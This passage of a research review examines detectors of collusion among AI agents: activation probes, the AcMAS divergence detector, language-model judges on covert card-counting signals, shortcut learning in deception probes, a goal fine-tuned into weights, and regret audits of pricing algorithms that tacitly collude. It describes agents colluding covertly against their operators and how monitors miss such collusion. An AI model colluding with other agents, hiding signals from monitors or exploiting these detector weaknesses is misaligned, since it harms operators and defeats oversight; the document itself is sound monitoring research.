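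Transfer was harder for every model. On Llama, the top-two test had an AUROC of 0.92 but a recall of only 38% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That recall is a rough figure because Transfer has only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of almost 3%.

Collusion in the Transfer tasks was even harder to detect in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues put eight agents in each task, two of them colluders, the AUROC of the highest score on Qwen fell from 0.84 to 0.51. This may be partly because six honest agents have more chances than two to produce a misleading high score. The method with sorted activations did best, at 0.64, and reached 0.74 with four colluders. On covert signalling, all five methods stayed at or very near 1.00.

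### How the judges did at blackjack

Rose and colleagues also gave language-model judges only the table talk from 20 collusive and 20 honest games and asked them to find the covert signalling.

| Judge | Help in its instructions | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | none | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | description and examples with other codes | 2 | 0 |
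| Qwen3 32B | examples from the committees | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | none | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | description and examples with other codes | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | examples from the committees | 11 | 0 |

Without help, the judges flagged either almost nothing or almost everything. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model, made no mistakes once it had a description and some examples of card counting. At least for these codes, then, the text contained enough information for a good enough model to detect them if it was told what to look for. In a real deployment, nobody may know in advance what to look for.

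The probes were trained only on committees, so Rose and colleagues regard the last row as the fairer comparison. A yes-or-no verdict has an AUROC of (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2, because ties count as half. Detecting 11 of 20 colluding games with no false alarms therefore gives (1 + 0.55 − 0)/2, or about 0.78, which is clearly below the best probes.

This comparison probably favours the probes somewhat, because each probe had a whole training set while the judge had only a few examples in its instructions. The judge might also have ranked the games better if it had given scores from 0 to 100 instead of yes-or-no answers. But Claude Sonnet 5 needs far more computation than a probe, which only adds up a few thousand numbers.

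### Measuring divergence from normal behaviour

Supervised probes need examples of collusion. AcMAS, the detector that Xu and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from normal behaviour instead:

1. Record agents at ordinary work, and save the activations from the last layer at the end of each response.
2. Scale each list of activations to length 1 and average the lists. The result is a prototype of normal behaviour.
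3. For each new response, calculate the divergence, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its activations and the prototype.
4. Flag the agent if the divergence exceeds a threshold, usually 0.12.

A response that points in the same direction as the prototype has a divergence of 0, and one at a right angle to it has a divergence of 1. The threshold of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. About 50 recordings are enough for a good prototype. The prototype includes no attacks, but the method still uses some labels, because Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using cases they knew were normal or compromised.

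When the agents work in rounds, AcMAS also updates the prototype after each round. The new prototype is 70% the old one and 30% the average of the agents that passed the last check. This lets the prototype follow changes in the discussion. But any compromised agent that passes the check also becomes part of the new definition of normal. Xu and colleagues leave open what would happen if an attacker exploited this gradually.

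The AcMAS experiments tested attacks from outside the group. The attacker plants misleading material in an agent's instructions, tool outputs or memory. In one example, an agent's memory falsely states that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England, and the error spreads to the other agents' answers. None of the attacks involves two agents that agree to work against their operator. The activations of colluders might also diverge from the prototype, but these experiments don't test that.

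The table shows average results over five sets of tasks, including those for the two graph detectors.

| Detector | Synchronised rounds: recall / false alarms | Irregular timing: recall / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 94% / 5% | 93% / 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 80% / 23% | 51% / 48% |
| BlindGuard | 61% / 33% | 39% / 55% |

When timing was irregular, G-Safeguard flagged honest agents almost as often as compromised ones, and BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than compromised ones. AcMAS's performance hardly changed, because it checks each agent on its own, without using the graph. The true gap between AcMAS and the two graph detectors may be smaller, because the graph detectors' results varied widely between runs and were reported by the developers of a competing method.

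A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high when monitoring a group, because each meeting involves many checks. Checking the laptop committee's five agents in each of four rounds takes 20 checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of honest meetings would have at least one.

AcMAS tries to repair a flagged agent without removing it. It moves the agent's activations toward the prototype, with a bigger shift if the divergence is large, and the model then regenerates its response. In the tests, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 85–91% to 2–5%, and the groups finished at least 96% of their tasks. With G-Safeguard, which isolates the agents it flags, the groups finished between 68% and 90%.

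The prototype depends heavily on the kind of task it was built from. When Xu and colleagues built one from 100 recordings of agents answering common-sense questions and applied it to agents using tools, AcMAS flagged every honest case. Adding 100 recordings of normal tool use made no difference, and the false-alarm rate was still 16% after adding 200 and 7% after 300. Computing a new prototype from scratch is quicker because it takes only 50 to 100 recordings of normal behaviour.

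## Checking whether a detector has learned collusion or a shortcut

Only the colluders in the probe experiments had an instruction to collude, so the probes may have learned to recognise the instruction. That would be shortcut learning, where a model learns a feature that happens to predict the labels in its data instead of the feature its designer intended. Suppose a school district has only caught vote traders at Friday meetings. A detector trained on its records could learn to flag Fridays, pass every test on those records, and miss a trade made on a Tuesday.

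Mohsin and Rahman designed their benchmark to expose shortcuts like this in collusion detectors by including honest agents that resemble colluding ones. For example, a detector that flags any private briefing will also flag the honest coordinators, who are privately briefed to check the evidence. Mohsin and Rahman report 2,500 committee episodes, although their detailed list adds up to 4,300. They also report 1,476 episodes of a second task, in which a board reviews a flawed change to a computer program.

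An early version of the benchmark had no such look-alikes, and a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on it. But the probe scored failed attempts as high as successful ones and flagged every lone deceiver, although a lone deceiver has nobody to collude with. Mohsin and Rahman took this as a sign of a shortcut and added the look-alikes. They also wrote each private instruction in five ways and tested every probe on a wording absent from its training data.

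### When a score can be credited to one cause

A probe trained to separate two groups can use anything that differs between them. Colluders differ from ordinary honest agents in at least three ways: they have the instruction, they have a collusive goal, and they have decided to act on it. A high AUROC on this comparison can't show which of these differences the probe uses. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that a score can be credited to a single cause only if the two groups differ just in that cause and in what the agents write as a result.

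A detector that scored every episode 1 if an agent was instructed to collude, and 0 otherwise, would have an AUROC of 1 for separating colluders from uninstructed agents. Its AUROC would be 0.5 for separating colluders from agents that were instructed to collude but declined, because both groups would score 1 and every comparison would be a tie.

Mixing the two kinds of honest case hides the problem. Of Mohsin and Rahman's 1,900 honest committee episodes, 300 contain decliners. Against all 1,900, the imaginary detector has a seemingly good AUROC of (1,600 × 1 + 300 × 0.5)/1,900, or 0.92. But it gives the 300 episodes with decliners the same score as real collusion, so it can't catch any collusion without also flagging all of them, which means a false-alarm rate of at least 16%.

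### Scoring before the vote

An even simpler program could flag the laptop committee whenever anyone votes for Birch, the supplier with the weaker bid. Mohsin and Rahman tried this rule, and it separated successful collusion from honest episodes with an AUROC of 0.990. A high score was almost guaranteed, because they count an attempt as successful only if every colluder votes for the target option, and honest agents rarely vote for it. When they scored the episodes after the fourth round of discussion, before anyone had voted, the rule flagged nothing.

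Better detectors can also use the vote as a shortcut. Two language-model judges that read the public conversation had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. The vote is weaker evidence in the code-review task because honest boards also approve some flawed changes. The vote rule still had an AUROC of 0.98 there, but its recall was only 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Even if scoring is moved earlier, the test needs to include failed attempts as well as successful ones. In 81% of the successful attempts, at least one colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. The published figures imply that this happened in only about 16% of the failed attempts. Testing only on successful attempts therefore excludes most of the colluders who didn't argue publicly.

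Rose and colleagues did discard 14 of their 50 committee runs with instructed colluders, because the two colluders did not both vote for the target or showed no sign of coordinating. Mohsin and Rahman also say that Rose and colleagues scored their committees after the vote, but this is less clear. One appendix of Rose and colleagues' paper says the activations come from the three rounds of discussion, and another says they come from the final phase, when the agents submit their votes.

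### Adding agents who refuse

The decliners receive the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying that they have decided not to take part. They refuse in 681 of their 706 private replies.

Mohsin and Rahman applied the published probe recipe to their own data. The probe had an AUROC of 0.46 for colluders against decliners, which is about what guessing would achieve, and 0.60 for colluders against honest coordinators. The recipe trains a probe only on colluders and the uninstructed agents beside them, so training does not require the probe to distinguish following a secret instruction from merely receiving one.

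Xu and colleagues' detector AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations diverge from normal, had the same problem. Its code isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version of the detection step. At its own threshold, this version flagged:

| Agents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Decliners | 85% |
| Honest coordinators | 76% |
| Agents with no extra instruction | 19% |

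These results may somewhat understate how well AcMAS works. Xu and colleagues designed it to find agents that an attacker has compromised, and an operator might want to know about a decliner, since it has received a malicious instruction even though it refuses. But the detector flagged three quarters of the honest coordinators, which received nothing malicious. The original might also do better than the copy, which had a much higher false-alarm rate on ordinary agents than Xu and colleagues reported.

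Even the uninstructed agents were easy to separate from colluders. A logistic regression that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size reached an AUROC of 0.883. Its AUROC for separating colluders from decliners was 0.542, close to chance, so comparing colluders with decliners also guards against this kind of shortcut.

An obvious remedy is for the training data to include honest examples (negatives) that are hard to tell from collusion. Mohsin and Rahman call the result a hard-negative probe. It separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its recall on whole committees was 86%, compared with 6% for the published recipe.

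### Taking away the instruction

The decliners' note creates a new shortcut. A probe can separate the two groups perfectly by checking whether the instruction appears without the note, even with no information about what the agent decided.

To test for this, Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction and the private messages from each agent's context, the full text the model receives as input. They ran the same public messages through the model again and recorded new activations. The hard-negative probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from decliners fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

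They repeated the test in three other settings, having decided beforehand to count a setting as a successful replication if the AUROC was at least 0.90 with the instruction and at most 0.75 without it. Without the instruction, the AUROC was 0.746 on code review, 0.774 on committees of the larger Qwen3-32B model and 0.797 on committees of Mistral-Small-24B. Only code review therefore counts as a full replication, though the AUROC dropped substantially in all three settings. All the agents in these experiments are fairly small open models, and the results may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

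Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe mostly detects the instruction, but the deletion test alone doesn't establish this. An agent's activations depend on everything in its context, and the private messages that the test deletes include the agent's own agreement to collude. Even if the probe had been detecting the decision itself, the deletion would have removed most of the evidence of that decision. After the deletion, the groups differ only in what they wrote in public. The unfamiliar context may also have made the probe less accurate, since it had never been trained on colluders' messages without the instruction.

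Comparing agents with identical instructions is a more direct test. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hard-negative probe flagged 90% of the collusion episodes in which the colluders acted, and 59% of those in which they made no private deal and did not vote for the target. It flagged only 5% of the decliner episodes, so the refusal note made a much bigger difference than the absence of any collusive act.

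In another 900 episodes, the agents received the instruction plus a sentence saying the choice was theirs. By the looser of two definitions, 1,802 of these agents joined the scheme and 560 refused. Those that joined averaged 4.92 and those that refused averaged 2.17, on a scale where the average honest message scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

Mohsin and Rahman interpret this as a score that depends mostly on the prompt and partly on the decision. The split looks more even in the averages, where the prompt alone raises the score by about 2.2 and joining goes with a further increase of about 2.8. Either way, an honest agent that refuses a bribe still looks suspicious to a monitor.

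The timing of the alarms is consistent with this explanation. A live version of the monitor usually raised the alarm in the round when the instruction arrived, possibly before the colluders had done anything in public.

A probe for hidden instructions could still be useful, because an operator may not know that an attacker has slipped an instruction into an agent's input. But an operator who can read all the prompts can look for the instruction directly. A simple word-count classifier with access to the prompts and private messages had a recall of 49% at the 1% budget, and a capable language model would presumably do much better.

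### Why text monitors do worse

The hard-negative probe had a recall of 86%, compared with 25% for the best text monitor Mohsin and Rahman tried, a language-model judge. But this difference is little guide to how well each method uses its evidence, because the probe's input comes from an agent that has the instruction and the private messages in its context, while the judge sees only the public discussion.

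To find out how much evidence the minutes contain, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label every message as arguing for one option, the other, or neither. On a sample of 60 messages, its labels agreed with the majority of three human judges 97% of the time. They then trained a classifier on each agent's position in every round, including any changes.

This monitor caught only 5% of the committee attempts, compared with 36% in code review. It caught none of the committee attempts in which no colluder argued publicly for the target, while the hard-negative probe caught 77% of them.

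Mohsin and Rahman's own results contradict their description of the 5% as a ceiling for anyone who reads the public record. The judge reached 25% on the same task, and two trained text classifiers reached 18% and 20%. Colluders must therefore reveal something besides their positions, perhaps through their tone or the facts they leave out. The 5% is an estimate of what positions alone can show, and a better reader might find more in the text than any of these monitors did.

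Some of the attempts that left no public trace may barely count as collusion. Most of them failed, and in some the agents may have ignored the instruction. In 15.4% of all collusion episodes, Mohsin and Rahman's automatic check found no sign that the colluders had acted, and nobody reviewed these cases by hand. Whether a detector should flag them depends on whether the operator wants to catch the intention or the act.

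### Training a probe on free choices

The free choosers all received the same instruction, so a probe trained to tell those who joined from those who refused can't rely on it. Mohsin and Rahman call this a decision probe. For the main version, they used strict labels, counting an agent as joining only if it both agreed in private and voted for the target, which left 674 joiners and 560 refusers.

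The table compares the AUROC of the two probes. Every comparison also includes differences in what the agents themselves wrote, which the middle column does not list.

| Comparison | Other differences between the groups | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and decliners | refusal note, goal, decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, without the instruction and private messages | none | 0.61 | 0.73 |
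| Free choosers who joined and who refused | decision | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Episodes where colluders acted and where they did not | decision | 0.78 | – |

The decision probe did better than the hard-negative probe at separating free choosers, even in scenarios outside its training data. It also kept more of its accuracy when the instruction was removed. Mohsin and Rahman take these results as evidence that the activations contain the decision as well as the instruction.

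But the probe may have scored 0.98 partly by detecting that the agent has written "yes" to somebody. Each free chooser tells its partners in private whether it will take part, and this reply stays in its context. The honest coordinators, which also agree to things in private, were the probe's worst source of false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman themselves say that the probe responds more to private agreement than to secret intent.

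The score of 0.73 avoids this problem because the private messages are absent. But the activations now come from the public messages in an honest agent's context, so any difference between the groups must come from the public text. The result shows that colluders and decliners write differently in public and that the probe can detect the difference, but not that the activations contain a hidden decision that no reader of the messages could find. The score also depends on the labels, and fell to 0.62 when Mohsin and Rahman used only the votes to decide who had joined.

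The decision probe is a weak alarm for whole committees, catching 19% of the attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding honest agents without a collusion instruction to its training data raised this to 30%, and adding agents that could choose whether to coordinate honestly raised it to 45%. Mohsin and Rahman call these versions exploratory because they tried them after seeing the first results.

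More examples of joining would probably not help. When Mohsin and Rahman increased the number of joiners with strict labels from 160 to 674, recall rose only from 10% to 14%. With looser labels and extra honest examples, recall was 32% with 214 joiners and 30% with 1,802. They suspect that the model's size and the choice of honest examples limit recall.

### A goal in the weights

If a probe detects only instructions, it should fail on agents that have none. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by training a collusive goal into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. They registered the analysis and the success criterion in advance. The test had four steps:

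1. Collect replies from colluders who acted on their instruction, and delete the instruction from the context.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these replies, so that it learns to behave like a colluder without the instruction.
3. Fine-tune another copy in the same way on replies from honest coordinators, as a control.
4. Put each copy in the colluders' seats in ten new scenarios, where every agent receives the same honest instructions and those seats also get a neutral invitation to a private channel.

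The training worked in a pilot, where the agents with the implanted goal voted for the unsupported option 96% of the time, while the honest copy and the original model never did.

The hard-negative probe separated the agents with the implanted goal from the honest copy with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.928. Both were trained only on agents with instructions, so neither could have done this just by recognising an instruction in the prompt. A text classifier trained on these same episodes reached 0.807.

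The difference also appeared in messages sent before any colluder had publicly argued for the target. On these 474 messages, the hard-negative probe had an AUROC of 0.991. Many of these agents, however, had already argued for the target in private. When Mohsin and Rahman also excluded messages sent after that point, only 133 remained. The hard-negative probe still reached 0.970, but the decision probe fell to 0.668, with a 95% confidence interval (0.50 to 0.79) that includes chance.

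Perhaps both the instruction and the training give the agent an active goal, and the probe detects that goal. An intervention by Mohsin and Rahman supports this. When they erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction made no real difference. But adding the probe's direction to decliners' activations didn't make them collude, so the direction doesn't seem to control the decision.

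Another explanation is that the fine-tuned copy picked up the colluders' way of writing along with their goal. The probe learned from instructed colluders and the copy from such colluders' replies, so the probe might recognise a shared style. The honest copy controls for fine-tuning in general but not for this style. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that they can't rule this explanation out. They also point out that without the instruction the training replies contain no motive, so the copy may have learned a general habit of pushing the weaker option, which is closer to sabotage than to collusion.

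The probes would also have made poor alarms in this test. At the threshold set on instructed agents, the hard-negative probe flagged every episode with the implanted goal, but also 21% of those with the honest copy and 28% of those with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms, but it flagged only 14% of the episodes with the implanted goal.

Probes did worse in earlier research on single models. Mohsin and Rahman cite a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues, in which probes trained on general examples of deception had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57 on behaviour trained into the weights. Mohsin and Rahman's probes had an easier task, since their training data came from the same kind of committee as their test data.

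### What the earlier safeguards could rule out

Rose and colleagues do not discuss these tests, but they acknowledge that the probes may partly use spurious correlations, and they describe several precautions.

As a precaution, Rose and colleagues put the instruction only in the colluders' system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context, and gave all four agents the same final request to vote. A probe could still detect the instruction at that request, because activations at any point depend on all the earlier text, including the system prompt. Rose and colleagues assume that a difference in activations there must come from how each agent represents its role, but it could also come from the wording of the instruction.

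The control probe, trained to separate two random halves of the honest agents, also can't show whether the real probe detected collusion, the instruction or both. Neither half had the instruction, so the control probe would score near chance in all three cases.

Rose and colleagues also argue that the probes' success on new tasks counts against a pure prompt artefact. That success is evidence that the probes don't just recognise particular phrases from the committee prompts, but they could still be detecting secret instructions, which the colluders in the new tasks also had. In the blackjack game, for example, the prompt makes the player a secret member of a card-counting team. A probe that had learned a general representation of "I have secret instructions" would transfer very well to blackjack, which may help explain the near-perfect scores there.

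The 14 discarded committee runs might have helped to settle the question. In some of them, the agents told to collude may have read the instruction and ignored it, which would make them natural decliners. Comparing their scores with those of the active colluders would have been a small but useful test.

### Similar findings for single models

Deception detectors for single models have the same problem, and some training recipes make it explicit. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common recipe. Researchers feed the model a factual statement twice as its own answer, once after a prompt that asks for honesty and once after a prompt that asks for dishonesty. They train the probe to predict which prompt came before the statement. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't use the truth of the completed statement. This removes one shortcut, but the prompt is still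 the only difference between the two cases.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on cases where the model was instructed to lie but answered correctly. These cases made up 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 for real lies and 0.999 for these correct answers. In a 27-billion-parameter model, it was 1.000 and 0.998. The probe evidently responded to the situation the prompt created and not to whether the model lied.

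These correct answers may not all be refusals, because a model might try to lie, get the facts wrong and give the right answer by accident. Kumar accepts that the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive, and that the data can't distinguish this from simply recognizing the prompt.

Kumar also found a shortcut that was easier to fix. Probes trained on ordinary prose fell to chance on the largest model when it wrote in unusual styles, such as pirate talk or poetry. After training on four of the styles, the probes reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on four others. More varied training data helped because style and deception could be varied separately. It can't remove the instruction shortcut as long as every deceptive example comes with an instruction to deceive.

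Mohsin and Rahman mention another parallel, a 2026 study by Kale and Vishwanath of probes for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input). Message position and length alone were enough to pass the usual test for such probes.

Other evidence suggests that probes can detect more than the prompt. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a model that had learned to answer harmful requests deceptively without a system prompt instructing it to. Probes still separated its deceptive and honest behaviour. Steering the model with the probe's direction also changed how dishonest its answers were, so the probe seems to detect something that helps produce them.

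*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a test much like the one with the free choosers. It asks a model a multiple-choice question ten times, keeps the question only if the answer is the same every time, and treats that answer as the model's belief. It then adds a hint that favours a different answer and asks again up to 16 times. If the model believes C and the hint favours A, it may answer A on some attempts and C on others. Both answers follow the same prompt, so a probe can't separate them by detecting the hint. The procedure left between 197 and 601 questions per model.

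Some of the answers labelled deceptive in this test may be honest, because a hint can persuade a model that A is correct as well as pressure it into answering A. A probe that gave those honest answers low scores would be right, but the test would count the scores as errors.

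## Looking for collusion that nobody instructed

The colluders in the probe experiments started with an instruction or, in one test, with a goal that researchers had trained into them. Agents can also collude when their only goal is to do well at an ordinary task. The best-studied examples are pricing programs.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Suppose Alder and Birch each let a program set the daily price of its laptops. Each program receives both firms' past prices and its own firm's profit, and its only objective is to maximise that profit. Prices are competitive when neither firm could earn more that day by changing only its own price. If both firms charge more than the competitive price, both can earn more, but each could earn still more for a day by undercutting the other.

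Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market like this with Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, such as each combination of yesterday's prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one. It then updates the estimate for the price it used:

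new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow's situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is $10,000, today's profit is $1,400, and the best estimate for tomorrow is $9,500. The new estimate is 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × (1,400 + 0.95 × 9,500), or about $10,043.

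Because the formula includes tomorrow's situation, a program can learn that a price cut today leads to low profits later. The programs in the experiment learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts, although they exchanged no messages and nobody had told them to cooperate.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, review the evidence for and against pricing algorithms learning to collude. Klein (2021) found a similar pattern of reward and punishment. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that prices at German petrol stations rose substantially in markets with two firms after both had switched to pricing algorithms. But Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that prices can look collusive because the programs explored too little. A program that stops trying lower prices too early may miss one that would earn more. Den Boer and colleagues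 (2022) examined the Q-learning method itself and concluded that the 2020 simulations are not enough to show that such programs systematically learn to collude.

Customers overpay whether programs collude or merely get stuck at a high price. The difference matters for a detector, though, because a stuck program wouldn't be expected to punish rivals that undercut it.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models can also set prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of the models' instructions could substantially affect the prices. A monitor that searches the prompts for an instruction to collude would find none here. Forbidding collusion may not be enough either. Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibitions alone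 did not prevent collusion when the agents were under pressure to optimise.

### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone can't show whether the programs are colluding, since they could also be stuck or have high costs. A more direct test is to interfere with one of the programs:

1. Let both programs run until their prices settle.
2. Override Birch's program for one day and set a lower price.
3. Hand control back, and record both prices until they settle again.
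4. Compare Birch's profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to roughly their old level. The table shows made-up profits for Birch in a test of this kind.

| Day | Birch's profit if both keep $600 | Birch's profit after a forced cut to $500 on day 1 |
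|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,400 | $1,900 |
| 2 | $1,400 | $600 |
| 3 | $1,400 | $900 |
| 4 | $1,400 | $1,200 |
| Total | $5,600 | $4,600 |

The cut earns Birch an extra $500 on the first day but costs it $1,500 over the next three. A program that has learned this has an incentive to keep its price at $600. If Alder's program had not reacted, the cut would have been profitable, and the high price would look more like a failure to explore.

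An honest seller can fail this test just by competing, because the best response to a lower price is often to lower one's own. Alder's behavior after Birch returns to $600 is more informative. If Alder stays far below its usual price, it is giving up profit that day, which looks like punishment. But Alder may not have detected yet that the sale is over. The forced price may also put Alder's program in a situation it has rarely met, where its estimates are poor and its reaction is weak evidence. Repeating the test with cuts of different sizes would help separate these explanations.

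The investigator needs control over at least one program, or copies of both that can run in a simulated market. Hartline and colleagues doubt that such testing can clear a program. A real pricing program has too many possible inputs to test them all, and the inputs in the live market may differ from the simulated ones. A program could also behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

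For language-model agents, the investigator can change a message instead of a price. On the laptop committee, this would mean replaying the meeting without agent 2's message to agent 4 and checking whether agent 4 still votes for Birch. Rose and colleagues' strict definition of collusion similarly requires that an agent would stop acting harmfully if some earlier communication were removed. In practice, they use a weaker definition because replays aren't always possible.

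### Measuring what a seller gave up

Another approach is to calculate regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned by using a different pricing policy against the same demand and the same rival prices. Suppose each laptop costs Alder $400, and its program can charge $500, $550 or $600. Demand is strong on days 1 and 2 and weak on days 3 and 4. These made-up figures show Alder's profit on each day:

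| | Days 1 and 2 | Days 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Price actually charged | $600 | $500 |
| Daily profit at $500 | $1,200 | $800 |
| Daily profit at $550 | $1,500 | $300 |
| Daily profit at $600 | $1,400 | $0 |

Alder earned 2 × $1,400 + 2 × $800, or $4,400. The best single price for all four days, $500, would have earned only $4,000, so Alder seems to have nothing to regret. This comparison with one fixed price is called external regret.

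But every time Alder charged $600, it could have charged $550 and earned $100 more. This change would have raised its profit by $200 over four days, so its regret is $50 a day. Hartline and colleagues call this calibrated regret:

regret = the largest average gain from replacing each price *p* with another price σ(*p*), wherever *p* was charged

The rule σ can replace $600 with $550 and leave $500 unchanged. Calibrated regret accounts for whatever the seller knew about demand, because a seller that uses that knowledge will charge different prices on different days. The regret is still positive if a price was consistently too high for the days on which the seller charged it. Hartline and colleagues show that a colluding seller with inside knowledge of its customers can have zero external regret, because it earns so much from charging them different prices.

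Correlated prices don't count against a seller in this test. Hotels in a business district can all charge more during the week, when demand is higher, and still pass, as long as each hotel's price is a good response to the market.

The calculation deliberately leaves out retaliation. It assumes that Birch's prices would have been the same if Alder had charged $550, although Birch might have started a price war. Tacit colluders therefore have regret because they pass up short-term profit to avoid punishment. If the calculation included the price war, charging $600 could be the best policy and the collusion would disappear from the results. Economic theory predicts this problem because threats of punishment can make nearly any stable collusive outcome an equilibrium in a market that lasts long enough.

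One objection is that no sensible firm ignores how its rivals will react. Hartline and colleagues quote a 1988 opinion by Judge Breyer, who doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore those reactions. They reply that the demand is practical for algorithms, because known learning algorithms bring calibrated regret toward zero whatever the other sellers do.

### Auditing a seller from its own records

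Hartline and colleagues turn this idea into an audit of a single seller. The seller passes if its regret is low enough for some cost that the regulator considers plausible. The regulator doesn't need the program's source code or the other sellers' records.

The difficulty is that the records show how many laptops Alder sold at $600, but not how many it would have sold at $550. The audit therefore requires some randomness in the prices. In each round, the seller logs the probability it gave to every price, the price it drew, and the resulting sales. The auditor then estimates demand at a given price as follows:

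estimated demand = actual sales / probability of that price, if the seller charged it, and 0 otherwise

If Alder charges $550 with a probability of 5% and would sell 10 laptops at that price, the estimate is 200 in one round out of 20 and zero in the others. The average is the correct 10, but each individual estimate is far off.

The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, and the seller passes only if the total is no more than twice the target. If the lowest probability of any price is the same in every round, the margin is

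margin = *k* × highest price × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2*k*²/α) / *T*)

where *k* is the number of possible prices, π is that lowest probability, α is the accepted chance of error (not the learning speed from before), and *T* is the number of rounds. Take three prices, a highest price of $1,000, a lowest probability of 5%, 95% confidence and one customer per round. Reducing the margin to $10 per customer then requires about 470 million customers.

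The formula covers the worst case, so the actual error would usually be much smaller. But the seller has to pass with the full margin included, so an honest seller with too few customers would fail. The seller could shorten the audit by choosing random prices more often, but those prices can add to its regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) removes the requirement to give every price some probability, but leaves a better bound on the amount of data as an open problem.

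Honest sellers can also fail the audit because they optimise badly or are still learning. A shop that deliberately underprices to attract new customers has regret too, although its customers benefit. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same, so a firm whose supplier keeps changing its prices may appear to make mistakes. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller can fail without having colluded, but argue that a regulator can fairly require low regret anyway because good algorithms can achieve it.

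### Hiding behind a higher cost

Colluders can also pass. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, converted here to dollars, each customer values each firm's laptop at somewhere between $0 and $1,000, with every value equally likely. The customer buys whichever laptop is the better deal, if either is worth its price. Alder's cost is $100 and Birch's is $200. The competitive prices are about $500 and $550, but the two sellers can earn more in total by colluding at about $600 and $660.

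In this market, Alder earns about $171 per customer by colluding and about $160 by competing. If Birch stays at $660, Alder's best reply is a price of about $521, which would earn it about $177. Its regret is therefore $6 per customer, much less than the $10 margin of error above, even though its price is 20% too high.

The regret also depends on Alder's true cost, which the regulator may not know. The table shows Alder's lowest regret over the range of costs that the regulator considers plausible.

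| What the regulator knows about Alder's cost | Lowest regret per customer |
|---|---|
| exactly $100 | $6.20 |
| between $50 and $150 | $2.90 |
| between $50 and $300 | $0 |

With the widest range, Alder can pass as an honest seller whose cost is about $258, because $600 would be the right price at that cost. The experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* confirm that a regulator who knows very little about costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level. The paper suggests that such cases may need legal analysis beyond the audit. A seller can also hide collusion by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

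### Regret in a shared task

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also use regret in *Colosseum*, a framework for auditing collusion among language-model agents that are supposed to cooperate. In a shared task, regret can measure how far the group's result falls short of the best possible. This shortfall is a loss to the people the agents work for, whereas the seller's regret was profit the seller gave up.

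Suppose Alder and Birch offer laptops at the same price, but Alder's are worth $90,000 to the school district and Birch's are worth $75,000. Choosing Birch gives the committee a group regret of $15,000. If honest committees average $4,000 of regret on the same bids because they sometimes misread the delivery terms, only the remaining $11,000 needs another explanation.

This kind of audit requires a score for every outcome the group could have chosen. The designer of a test environment can supply those scores, but a real district usually can't, because it set up the committee to find out which laptops were better. Honest agents can fail the audit because they lack information or ability, and colluders can pass it when their attempt doesn't succeed. More than half of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committee experiments failed, and many of these probably didn't make the group's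 choice any worse. Regret is therefore better for measuring the damage from collusion than for catching every attempt.

### Trying the probes without an instruction

A learned detector might not need prices, costs or scores if it recognised something common to all collusion. Rose and colleagues tested this using an environment from a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents must accept or reject each other's work. A bug limits message length, so neither agent can send enough for the other to check properly. Some agents accept the work anyway.

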